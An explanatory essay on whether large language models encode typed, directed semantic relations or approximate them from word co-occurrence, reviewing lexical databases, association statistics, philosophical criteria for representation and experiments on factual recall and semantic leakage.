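# Whether large language models represent semantic relations or approximate them from co-occurrence

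## Relations, co-occurrence and what it means to represent something

A semantic relation is a typed link between two concepts or entities. Part-of links a wheel to a car, used-for links a car to driving, kind-of links a robin to a bird, and capital-of links Paris to France. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and they easily produce sentences that state such relations. Linguists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what makes this possible. A model might have an internal state that stands for "part of", including its type and direction. Or it might have learned only that "wheel" and "car" frequently appear together, which is often sufficient to get the sentence right.

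A model that has learned only which words are associated can answer the obvious question about a relation but not the less obvious ones. Given the words "a wheel is part of a", it continues with "car", because few nouns are more strongly associated with "wheel". But it has no basis for rejecting "a car is part of a wheel", because the association is just as strong when the words are swapped. It also cannot distinguish "part of" from "used for", because the association is the same whatever phrase connects the two words. A model that has learned the relation should reject the swapped sentence and accept "a car has wheels". It should also be able to relate a part to a whole when the two never appeared together in its training text, provided the context makes clear what they are.

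### Relations as ordered triples

The standard notation for a semantic relation is a triple of a first term, a relation type and a second term. The triple (wheel, part-of, car) is true, but swapping the terms to get (car, part-of, wheel) makes it false, and changing the relation type to get (wheel, used-for, car) makes it a different claim. Linguists call relations between the meanings of ordinary words lexical relations. Other triples, like (Paris, capital-of, France), record facts about named entities. In a part-whole relation, the part is the meronym and the whole is the holonym. In a kind-of relation, the narrower term ("robin") is the hyponym and the broader one ("bird") is the hypernym.

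Relations differ in what happens when their terms are swapped or linked in a chain. In the table, x R y means that x has relation R to y.

| Property | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If x R y, then y R x | Opposite-of: day and night, night and day |
| Asymmetry | If x R y, then never y R x | Kind-of: a robin is a kind of bird, a bird is not a kind of robin |
| Antisymmetry | If x R y and y R x, then x and y are the same thing | "At most" among numbers: if a ≤ b and b ≤ a, then a = b |
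| Transitivity | If x R y and y R z, then x R z | Kind-of: robin, bird, animal |
| Inverse | S is the inverse of R if x R y exactly when y S x | Has-part is the inverse of part-of |

A directed relation is one in which order matters, as it does for part-of, used-for, kind-of and capital-of.

Asymmetry and antisymmetry are easy to confuse, most often for the part-of relation. Philosophers who study parts and wholes tend to count everything as a part of itself. Under that convention, part-of can be antisymmetric but not asymmetric, because the wheel is part of the wheel in both orders. In ordinary English nobody calls a wheel a part of itself, so part-of is asymmetric. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, adopt the philosophers' convention but then define antisymmetry by the formula for asymmetry, which contradicts that convention. The error doesn't affect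 their experiments, because they test pairs of different words, and for such pairs both properties require the swapped sentence to be false.

Transitivity causes more trouble. A feather is part of a wing, a wing is part of a bird, and a feather is part of a bird. But a branch is part of a tree, a tree is part of a forest, and hardly anyone would say that a branch is part of a forest. Proietti and Lenci explain the failure with a taxonomy that Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann published in 1987. It splits part-of into six subtypes:

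- component and object (handle, cup)
- member and collection (tree, forest)
- portion and mass (slice, pie)
- stuff and object (gin, martini)
- feature and activity (paying, shopping)
- place and area (oasis, desert)

The inference holds only when every step in the chain uses the same subtype of part-of, and the step from branch to tree is a different subtype from the step from tree to forest. The linguist D. A. Cruse explained such failures differently. On his account, parthood does not carry across an attachment, so fingers are part of the hand but not of the arm, because the hand is attached to the arm. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) treats part-of as non-transitive. Because the theory is so unsettled, a model that rejects the inference from branch to forest may be doing well, and chains of parts are a poor test. The swapped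 sentence is a much safer one, which is why Proietti and Lenci chose it.

The wording of a test can mislead because "has" and "part of" do not always express a part-whole relation. "Mary has a son" has the same grammar as "the car has a wheel" but does not describe a part and a whole, and "the dog is part of the mammals" means that dogs are a kind of mammal. A model that accepts an odd "part of" sentence may have interpreted the phrase in one of its other senses.

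### WordNet and ConceptNet

Most of the word pairs in this research come from two databases. One is WordNet, which a group at Princeton University compiled by hand. It sorts words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense, and records relations between the sets, such as kind-of and part-of. Because these relations link senses, WordNet keeps "lead" the metal separate from "lead" the dog's leash.

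ConceptNet, which is larger and looser, is a graph of words and phrases with over 21 million labelled, weighted links among more than 8 million terms (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016, *ConceptNet 5.5*). Speer and colleagues align the links on a core set of 36 relations. A few of these, such as Synonym and Antonym, are marked as symmetric, while the asymmetric ones include PartOf ("a wheel is part of a car") and UsedFor ("a car is used for ..."). Most of the links come from the online dictionary Wiktionary. Much of the everyday knowledge, including PartOf and UsedFor, comes from volunteers who typed in facts for a project called Open Mind Common Sense or played games designed to collect them. Speer and colleagues set out to cover the common-sense meanings of words rather than named entities. For facts about named entities, such as how Paris is related to France, researchers turn to other sources,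 such as DBPedia, which extracts them from the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles.

ConceptNet and WordNet are both imperfect answer keys. A ConceptNet term is usually a bare word with no sense attached, so both kinds of "lead" share an entry. The official definitions of its relations, reproduced in *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020), are short. UsedFor, for example, is defined as "A is used for B; the purpose of A is B". Under these definitions HasA is often the reverse of PartOf, but not always, so a researcher who flips HasA links to make PartOf questions will produce some bad ones. WordNet has had surprising gaps. When Berland and Charniak checked its parts of a car in 1999, for *Finding Parts in Very Large Corpora*, the list included "tailfin" but not "wheel". Gaps like this can cause a model's correct answer to be marked wrong.

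Some relations are also hard to learn from text because speakers rarely state what they assume the listener already knows. *BagPack* (2009), which describes a general method for learning relations from text, makes this point with an example from ConceptNet, that a piccolo is used to make music. Sentences that state such a relation directly may be scarce, so a learner has to rely on indirect evidence.

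### Three statistics called co-occurrence

That indirect evidence consists of unordered counts, ordered counts and shared contexts. People who say that a model "only has co-occurrence" do not always mean the same kind of evidence.

The simplest is an unordered count: how often two words appear in the same sentence, whichever comes first. Raw counts favour common words, so the usual measure is pointwise mutual information, which compares the observed rate with the rate that chance would produce:

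PMI(x, y) = log2 [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

Here P(x) is the share of sentences that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 sentences, and "wheel" occurs in 1,000 of them, "car" in 5,000, and both in 200. If the two words occurred independently, they would appear together in about 0.001 × 0.005 × 1,000,000 = 5 sentences. They appear together in forty times as many, so their score is log2(40), or about 5.3. Swapping the words changes neither the 200 shared sentences nor the product of the two probabilities, so the score stays the same and doesn't indicate which word names the part. It doesn't indicate the type of relation either. If "driver" also occurred in 1,000 sentences, 200 of which contained "car", that pair would score 5.3 too, even though a driver is not a part of a car.

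An ordered count records which of two words comes first and, in its plainest form, ignores whatever stands between them. In 1990, Church and Hanks built such a measure on mutual information in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, counting how often one word came before another within a few words. In 44 million words of news text, "doctors" came before "nurses" 99 times and after it 10 times, while "bread" came before "butter" 15 times and after it once. But word order does not establish the direction of a relation. Doctors are neither parts nor kinds of nurses, and Church and Hanks attributed such imbalances to a range of biases, from sexism to syntax. Word order can also change while the relation stays the same, as in "the wheel of the car" and "the car's wheel".

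An ordered count can capture the direction of a relation if it also includes the words between the two words being related. If the invented collection contains "wheel of the car" thirty times and "car of the wheel" never, those counts distinguish the part from the whole. Berland and Charniak built a system on this idea, using about 100 million words of American newswire. They found five patterns in sentences where a known part and whole, "basement" and "building", appeared close together, and kept two of them, "building's basement" and "basement of a building". For each of six wholes, including car, book and hospital, the program collected the nouns that filled the part slot and ranked them with a statistical test. Five people judged the results, and by majority vote about 55% of the top 50 nouns and about 70% of the top 20 were parts. When Berland and Charniak instead ranked nouns that merely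 appeared next to the target word, only 8% were parts.

The results were sensitive to small changes in the connecting words. With "in" in place of "of", the candidate parts of a car included passengers, gunmen and cocaine. Even the better patterns produced "jalopy", from the phrase "a jalopy of a car". These counts of strings in text are co-occurrence statistics by any ordinary use of the term, and they indicate both the type and the direction of a relation, though unreliably. So a model that gets the direction of part-of right does better than an unordered count, but this does not show that it uses anything other than statistics of text.

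The last of the statistics does not require the two words to occur together. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, gives the example of "hungry" and "thirsty", which can each complete "the wolf is ..." and so share a context even if no sentence contains both. Shared contexts are the basis of the distributional hypothesis, which the American linguist Zellig Harris set out in "Distributional Structure" in 1954. It holds that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their contexts tend to differ. Lenci and Sahlgren, in *Distributional Semantics*, give the modern version, in which the similarity in meaning between two words is a function of the similarity of their linguistic contexts.

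Similarity, though, is symmetric and has no type. Synonyms share contexts, but so do opposites and pairs like "robin" and "bird". Sahlgren accepts this and does not consider it a defect, because people judge similarity quickly and consistently without asking what kind it is. Harris went a little further in a passage quoted by Cao and colleagues, allowing that when the surroundings of two words differ in a regular way, a linguist may state a relation between the words based on that regularity. As Cao and colleagues observe, he never worked out which regular differences would correspond to part-of or kind-of. His hypothesis therefore leaves open whether typed, directed relations can be recovered from text.

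A good score on a relational task is weaker evidence of a stored relation than it seems, because a method that doesn't record types of relation can also score well. Speer and colleagues took word vectors (lists of numbers, one list per word) learned from text and pulled together any two terms that ConceptNet links. The formula for the pull uses the weight of the link and ignores its type and direction. The resulting vectors scored 56.1% on analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, slightly below the average human test-taker, even though such questions appear to test knowledge of relations.

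### What a language model computes

A language model can use all of these statistics at once, and it combines them in ways that nobody chose. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates each token's vector, drawing on the tokens before it. The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model that Cao and colleagues examined, has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so after "a wheel is part of a" the token "car" should get a high probability. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. (Some models, such as BERT, learn to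 fill in a blank from the words on both sides.) No step in this procedure explicitly involves relations, so if a hidden state does represent part-of, the model learned to represent it because that helped with prediction.

### Four tests for representing a relation

Machine learning researchers often call any hidden state a "representation", and in that sense every model represents everything it processes. Two philosophers have proposed criteria for the stricter sense used in cognitive science, in which an internal state stands for something and thereby helps to explain what the system does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria: information, use and misrepresentation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions, including that the state supports robust behaviour. Neither takes representation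 in this sense to require consciousness. Together, their proposals give four tests for whether a model represents a relation.

To begin with, the information has to be there. The measure is mutual information, the average of the pointwise score over all combinations of values:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Hidden states carry information about a relation to the extent that knowing them reduces uncertainty about it. If half of a set of word pairs are part-whole pairs, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given pair is part-whole, and hidden states that settle every case carry the full bit. Researchers estimate this information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the relation off hidden states. But carrying information about a relation is far too weak a test of representing it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption,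 a model's hidden states contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Yetman makes the philosophical version of this point with a paper map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, though nobody thinks it represents the ink.

The relation must also extend to new words. Yetman contrasts robust behaviour with a look-up table, which stores memorised answers. A table that lists "car" under "wheel, part of" can answer that question, but not one about a pair it lacks. Robust behaviour survives small changes in circumstances, including changes the system has never encountered. For a relation, these are new wordings and new pairs. The probe must generalise too, since it might learn only that "car" is usually a whole. Cao and colleagues guard against this by splitting their data by word. If "body"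 and "leg" appear as a pair in the probe's training set, no test pair contains either word, in the singular or the plural.

Robustness does not require accuracy. Someone who reads the map of Toronto with the compass reversed will get lost systematically, but Yetman still counts that person as having a map. By the same reasoning, a model that took the part for the whole every time would always be wrong but would still distinguish the two roles. A model that got half of the cases wrong at random would have a weaker claim to representing them.

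Harding proposes testing whether the model uses the information through an intervention, a deliberate change to the hidden state. The researcher removes the information about the property, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows in what form the later layers read the information, so the researcher has to remove it for every plausible way of reading it. It is also hard to leave everything else unchanged, because one vector carries many things at once. Harding imagines a model that has to choose between "wave" and "waves" after "the man with the children". Erasing the number of the nouns might also scramble the model's record of the sentence's grammar, and the resulting error would then not be evidence that the model uses number. With wheel and car, the researcher might erase the topic of vehicles along with the part-of relation.

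The remaining test is whether the state can be wrong. Harding distinguishes a missing representation from a mistaken one. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether a car is part of a wheel. It may have no state for the relation and have answered from the strength of the association between "car" and "wheel". Or it may have a state that assigns the roles of part and whole, but have assigned them the wrong way round. Both errors produce the same answer, but in the second case an intervention that only swaps the roles should correct it.

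Yetman's conditions leave out misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which concerns beliefs rather than relations, accepts close counterparts of Harding's information and use conditions but calls misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. The test seems worth keeping for relations, because so much of the evidence consists of errors and one needs some way to tell these two kinds of error apart.

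Harding describes her criteria as building blocks rather than necessary and sufficient conditions, and Yetman offers his four as jointly sufficient while staying neutral on whether any of them is necessary. A state that passes every test therefore has a strong claim to represent the relation. Failing one test makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, and how much less depends on which test the state failed and how well the experimenters ran it.

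On the approximation view, models produce correct relational sentences from statistics about which words occur together and in what contexts, and no internal state represents the relation itself. On the representation view, learning to predict text has given models internal states that encode a relation's type and direction, extend to new cases and help produce the answer. On the partial-competence view, which Proietti and Lenci call "quasi-semantic", models capture some relations and some of their properties but miss inferences that any speaker of the language would draw, such as that the swapped sentence is false.

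## The case that models approximate relations from co-occurrence

The approximation view rests on three premises:

1. Training rewards a language model only for predicting text, so nothing requires it to learn relations as such.
2. Statistics that merely correlate with a relation, such as how many documents two words share, are enough to answer most of the questions that researchers use to test for the relation.
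3. Where the statistics favour one answer and the relation another, models tend to give the answer that the statistics favour.

### From form to meaning

The philosophical root of the view is an argument about what text contains. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system that learns only from linguistic form cannot learn meaning. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a link between form and something outside language, which they write as

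M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of things that speakers want to communicate, and M is the set of pairs that match expressions with what they are used to communicate. Understanding an expression means finding the right member of I for it. A collection of text contains only members of E, so on their account no amount of text is enough to learn M.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply used to follow similar messages.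 Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to send, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks. Bender and Koller similarly argue that nobody should expect a model to run a Java program if it has read a great deal of Java code but never seen what any of it does.

Bender and Koller's argument has held up poorly as a forecast of behaviour. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can usually work out what a short program will print. But besides text, most of them have learned from images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code, and Bender and Koller allow that a system with such extra signals might learn some meaning.

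The argument also bears less on relations than it seems to. Knowing what "wheel" refers to is different from knowing how "wheel" relates to "car", and Bender and Koller are mainly concerned with reference. They grant that a model could perhaps learn from form alone a graph of how the words in a sentence depend on each other, but they decline to call that meaning. A typed, directed link between "wheel" and "car" seems to be in the same category. The octopus could work out that people write "the wheel of the car" but not "the car of the wheel", that they say a car has wheels, and that "handle" and "cup" behave in the same way, all without any idea of what a wheel is. It would then have much of what Harding and Yetman require of a representation. A follower of Bender and Koller could still object that the octopus had learned only how people talk about wheels. But the approximation view is the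 stronger claim that the typed link is missing altogether.

The premise about training is true of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, but it does little to support the conclusion. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, however the model achieves it. An internal state that encoded the part-of relation would help with prediction, especially for pairs of words that rarely occur together, where co-occurrence counts are of little use. Bender and Koller come close to assuming otherwise when they write that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep up the pretence, which follows only if memorising is all it can do with the patterns it finds.

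### How far counts alone go

*Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) is the best-known test of what co-occurrence counts alone can predict, in this case facts about named entities. Its questions come from LAMA, which presents facts under 41 relations as sentences with the answer missing, such as "The capital of Canada is". Kang and Choi tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters (the internal weights that training adjusts). These models were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection, so Kang and Choi could count the documents in which a subject and a candidate answer both appeared, in any order and at any distance. They then answered each question with the candidate that had the highest count. With the candidates limited to answers that are correct for at least one fact under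 the same relation, this got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J, the largest of the models.

For a question about a capital, every candidate was a capital, so the list supplied the type of relation and counts were needed only to select one of the capitals. No question required rejecting a sentence with its terms swapped. The 60% result therefore shows that questions like these cannot distinguish a model that knows a relation from one that doesn't, but it doesn't show that counts amount to such knowledge. Kang and Choi also warn that co-occurrence may inflate models' scores.

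Ordinary words leave statistical traces too, and the traces differ by relation. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, took pairs of related words from WordNet and looked for them in 17.7 million sentences of American English. They measured the strength of co-occurrence with a statistic called G²:

G² = 2 Σ O · log(O / E)

The sum runs over four kinds of sentence: those with both words, those with only one or only the other, and those with neither. O is the observed number of sentences of each kind, and E is the number one would expect if the words occurred independently. In the invented collection from earlier, where "wheel" and "car" share 200 sentences instead of the expected 5, the pair would score about 1,134. Anything above about 6.6 is significant at the 1% level. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga also scored word order, from +1 if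 the more frequent word always comes first to −1 if it always comes second, and counted the words in between. For nouns they found:

| Relation | Average G² | Pairs that co-occur significantly | Average order score | Average distance in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 11,144 | 99% | 0.13 | 15 |
| Part-whole | 1,819 | 92% | 0.05 | 22 |
| Synonyms | 628 | 88% | 0.02 | 25 |
| Kind-of | 406 | 75% | 0.02 | 26 |
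| Unrelated | 19 | 36% | 0.01 | 30 |

The pairs "man"/"woman" and "child"/"parent" scored above 100,000 and pull up the average for opposites, but opposites also have the highest quartiles. An order score of 0.13 is a slight preference, equivalent to the more frequent word coming first in about 57 out of 100 sentences. When Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga scored order by role instead of frequency, wholes tended to come before their parts, while kind-of pairs had no clear order.

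A single unordered count cannot reveal the type of a relation, but the table shows that a guess based on several such statistics would beat chance. If two nouns appear together very often and close together, for example, a good guess is that they are opposites. This might explain why language models of every size complete sentences about opposites better than sentences about other relations. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga suggest that the pattern may help models learn opposites, or may give them a shortcut that works without that knowledge. They did not run any language models, so this remains a conjecture. Another possible explanation is that questions about opposites have fewer plausible answers. In their data, the more frequent noun in a pair of opposites had on average only 1.0 opposite, while the more frequent noun in a kind-of pair had 5.8 partners.

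The premise about test items is therefore well supported for facts about named entities and at least plausible for ordinary words. But it is a criticism of the tests, because a model that had learned the relations properly would pass them too.

### Where the statistics and the relation disagree

Errors are more informative, because a model that relies on counts should make a particular kind of error. Kang and Choi list several. GPT-J completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with "Google", which shares 5,167 documents with Bell Labs, when the answer was "Nokia", which shares 1,744. It had Yutaka Abe dying in Tokyo (43 shared documents) instead of Kyoto (14). (Their opening example, in which a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada, is hypothetical.)

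In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer shared more documents with the subject than the correct one did. Kang and Choi stress that this figure rises from 0% to 95% as the correct answer becomes rarer in documents about the subject. Much of that rise is arithmetic, because no wrong answer can have a higher count than a correct answer that appears in every document mentioning the subject, and a wrong answer needs very few shared documents to overtake a correct one that appears in almost none. Stronger evidence comes from cases where the correct answer appeared in only about 1% of the subject's documents. GPT-J's wrong answers there appeared in 26% of those documents on average, which random guesses would be very unlikely to do.

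The same data also count against the simplest version of the approximation view, in which a model always names the candidate with the highest co-occurrence count. If that were true, every wrong answer would have a higher count than the correct one, but only 38% of GPT-J's wrong answers did. Across all its errors, the correct answer appeared in an average of 46% of the documents that mention the subject, and the wrong answer in 35%. Co-occurrence clearly influences these models, but it can't be all they use.

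The influence of co-occurrence persisted in larger models and after further training. Accuracy still rose with co-occurrence in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though Kang and Choi had to use counts from the Pile because those models' training data is unpublished. The same was true of the smaller models after further training on 70% of the facts. When Kang and Choi left the facts with the highest counts out of this training, GPT-J learned more of the rare facts in the training set but did no better on rare facts outside it. This last result is little evidence about relations, since nobody can infer where one person died from where other people did.

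Similar drops occur in other tasks. Bender and Koller cite work by Niven and Kao on BERT, an early language model. BERT did remarkably well at picking the assumption behind an argument, but its performance fell to chance when the experimenters added negated copies of the test items. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) examines how models judge whether one sentence follows from another. It reports that they tend to be right when a frequency pattern in the sentences agrees with the correct answer, and are wrong more often when the pattern is weak or points to a wrong answer.

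One way to remove co-occurrence cues between ordinary words is to replace the words with their definitions. In *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026) gave 17 models pairs of dictionary definitions that did not contain the words they defined, and asked how the two were related. Without worked examples, only eight models did significantly better than a random baseline. The low scores fit the approximation view, but definitions are harder to work with than words for reasons unrelated to co-occurrence, and the models had to answer with a single digit and no intermediate reasoning.

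### Semantic leakage

Associations can also affect a model's text when they are irrelevant to what the prompt asks. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage. The literal meaning of an idiom can also leak. After a prompt in which a woman "got cold feet" before speaking, a model wrote that the next day she hurt her ankle.

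Gonen and colleagues measured the effect with 109 prompts, each paired with a control version that left out the irrelevant concept. Their Leak-Rate is the percentage of cases in which the continuation of the full prompt is closer in meaning to the concept than the continuation of the control, with ties counting half. A model that did not leak would score 50%. All 13 models tested, from the GPT and Llama families, scored between 61% and 86%, depending on the model and which of three automatic similarity measures was used. Two people who did not know the study's purpose also compared the continuations of one large Llama model. Their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, slightly below its automatic scores. Llama models with extra training to follow instructions mostly leaked more than those without it.

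Smaller models may leak less because they respond less to details in the prompt. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest generally had the lowest leakage rate, but it also tended to write the same continuation whatever colour the prompt mentioned. The 3-billion-parameter model often leaked more than the 7-billion one, mostly because it kept repeating the colour. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) extends the idea to a word that a model is told to hide, and tests whether another model can detect the word's influence on an unrelated piece of creative writing.

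Leakage does not by itself prove that models have only associations, partly because the Leak-Rate compares a model with itself on a shorter prompt, not with how people would continue the same sentences. A person who reads "He likes koalas. His favourite food is" may well assume that the first sentence is there for a reason. *Guilt by Association* (2026) makes it less likely that such an assumption explains the leakage. The Leak-Rate barely changed when prompts attributed the concept to somebody else instead of the person in question, and every model stayed above chance even when the names differed. So the models seem to lose track of who likes what, or at least the concept seems to affect their continuations regardless.

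The content of the leaks is less favourable to the approximation view. GPT-4o answered the koala prompt with eucalyptus leaves, which koalas eat, rather than with some other associated word such as "Australia". The model may have retrieved the typed relation between an animal and its food and attached it to the wrong subject. Alternatively, "favourite food" may have raised the probability of all foods and "koalas" the probability of everything related to koalas, which would favour eucalyptus because it is both. Either process would produce the same output, so leakage shows that associations influence the answer, but not that they are the only influence.

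### Teaching a model the same fact in two ways

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tried to separate knowledge of co-occurrence from knowledge of facts experimentally. They invented names for countries and cities and paired each city with a real animal, so that no model could have seen the facts before. Copperton, for example, is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. They then wrote one set of training texts that stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings, and another that only alluded to it. In their real-world illustration, a text of the second kind might say that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then that the capital city of France is coloured green. To predict "green", a model has to work out which city is the capital and find its colour. The word "France" does not directly indicate the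 answer, because it appears in the same passage as all three cities.

After training versions of Llama 3 and Gemma on one set or the other, Zhang and colleagues compared two ratios:

Comparison ratio = P("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(another city after the same words)

Negation ratio = P("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is") / P("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not")

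A model that had learned only which words go together should have a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio close to 1, because inserting "not" doesn't change the association. The models trained on direct statements showed this pattern. The models trained on allusions also favoured Copperton over other cities, but they lowered its probability after "not".

The models also differed in how well they could use the facts. Both versions of Llama 3 8B answered every direct question correctly. On multiple-choice questions about the same facts, the version trained on statements scored 58.2% and the version trained on allusions scored 98.8%. On questions that combine two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, they scored 38.8% and 92.5%. A similar gap appeared on questions that reverse a fact. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did no better when trained on direct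 statements, scoring 42.5% on multiple choice and 35.0% on the two-fact questions.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the layers that store each kind of knowledge. They undid the new training one layer at a time, starting from the bottom of the model or from the top, and noted when performance collapsed. Multiple-choice answers always depended on the lowest third of the layers. Direct answers depended on the same layers in the models trained on allusions, but on the middle layers in those trained on statements. They conclude that models store co-occurrence statistics mainly in the middle layers and factual associations only in the lower ones.

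This suggested two remedies. One is to rewrite training texts as allusions. On real facts recently added to Wikipedia, this raised Llama 3 8B's score on questions that combine several facts from 61.3% to 74.6%, with almost no change on simple questions. The other is to keep the plain statements but erase some of what the model learned from them. After a first round of training, Zhang and colleagues reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their earlier values and trained the model again on the same text. The reset removes the shortcut, so the model again makes errors that training can correct, and the lower layers keep learning. On the invented facts, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3%. Training only the lower layers from the start did not work, apparently because the shortcut then forms there instead. This makes it doubtful that either kind of knowledge inherently belongs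 to particular layers.

The experiment may not have isolated the effect of co-occurrence. The allusive texts weaken the link between two names, but they also give the model practice at recalling a fact and applying it to a list of options, which is close to what a multiple-choice question requires. They may not even equalise the counts over the whole set of texts, because the true capital must appear every time, while the experimenters drew the other cities at random. The experiment also gave finished models further training on a handful of facts, which may not resemble how a model learns in pretraining.

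Even so, this is probably the best evidence for or against the premise about training. Training used next-word prediction on both sets of texts, but it produced associations of little use for reasoning from one set and usable facts from the other. Next-word prediction can therefore reward learning more than co-occurrence when the text leaves no easier way to predict.

### Frequency and the form of storage

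The main reply to the approximation view is that frequency may determine whether a model learns a relation without determining how the model stores it. A document that mentions both Paris and France often states or implies that Paris is the capital of France, which is why Kang and Choi chose to count shared documents. That count is therefore also a rough measure of how often a model has encountered the fact, and any learner, including one that stores typed relations, should do better on facts it has encountered more often.

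Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, made these counts much more accurate. They trained twelve small models, with up to 1 billion parameters, on a copy of English Wikipedia in which they had marked 400 million mentions of people, places and other entities. These include indirect mentions, so a passage that calls the Buffalo Bills "the team" still counts as mentioning them. The number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer predicted a model's accuracy better than the number that mention either one, and better than the popularity of their Wikipedia pages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a similarly strong link between a fact's frequency and its recall in many languages, starting early in training.

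But frequency did not explain everything Gottesman and colleagues observed. Their largest model forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared in more than a thousand passages and learned 8% of those that appeared in ten or fewer. Learning peaked later for facts about countries than for facts about religion. For very frequent facts, the model was more often right when the passages referred to both entities by name, such as "Donald Trump" rather than "the 47th president".

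One of their experiments is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that a model gives whichever answer is most strongly associated with the subject. They put a false statement in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked for the capital. As expected, the model repeated the false answer more readily when the true answer had rarely occurred with the subject in training. But it also did so more readily when the false answer had rarely occurred with the subject. If answers depended only on the strength of association, the model should have repeated a false answer more readily when that answer had often occurred with the subject.

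Co-occurrence counts can also become less predictive of what a model learns as training goes on. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) used speech addressed to children, with separate tokens for things in the scene and for the words spoken about them, and measured how much a scene token helped a model predict the matching word. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, co-occurrence counts explained the early gains but not the later ones. In LSTMs, an older type, the counts explained more and more of the differences between words, but the models gained little. Both had access to the same statistics, so what a model learns from them also depends on its architecture. For facts about named entities, frequent co-occurrence may even encourage models to store relations in a simple linear form. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining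 Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.82 between how often subject and object co-occur and how well a linear map captures the relation.

Models can fail to apply a kind-of relation when they have to recall it from training, even if they can apply it when it is in the prompt. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which seeing "A robin is a bird" during pretraining did not lead models to assign a higher probability to "Robins can fly". Models did draw the inference when the same sentence was in the prompt.

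## The case that models represent relations

Someone who holds the representation view would argue roughly as follows:

1. Text contains more than words that occur near each other. It also contains word order and explicit patterns such as "the wheel of the car".
2. Learning the relation itself helps a model predict such text, because one relation covers a great many pairs of words.
3. Models apply relations correctly to names they have never met, so they can't be relying on associations between those names.
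4. When researchers change particular internal states, a model applies a different relation, or the same relation to different terms, as one would expect if those states stood for the relation and its terms.

The claim about text is the easiest to accept. Berland and Charniak's program used patterns of this kind to find parts of cars and buildings. People who hold the approximation view can agree that the patterns exist, but they would dispute what a model learns from them.

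### Meaning as a role among concepts

Bender and Koller argued that their octopus lacked meaning because it had never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this assumes a word's meaning depends on what it refers to. People understand "perpetual motion machine", which refers to nothing, and can think about an aphid-sized accordion. Even a concrete term like "postage stamp" is hard to define by pointing at stamps, because a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. Something is a stamp, roughly, because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter.

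In philosophy, conceptual role theory is the view that the meaning of a term such as "postage stamp" lies largely in how the concept relates to others, such as payment, letters and delivery. If that is right, a model's meanings would consist of relations among its internal states. The training data or training objective alone could not rule out such meanings, and one would have to examine how the states relate to each other.

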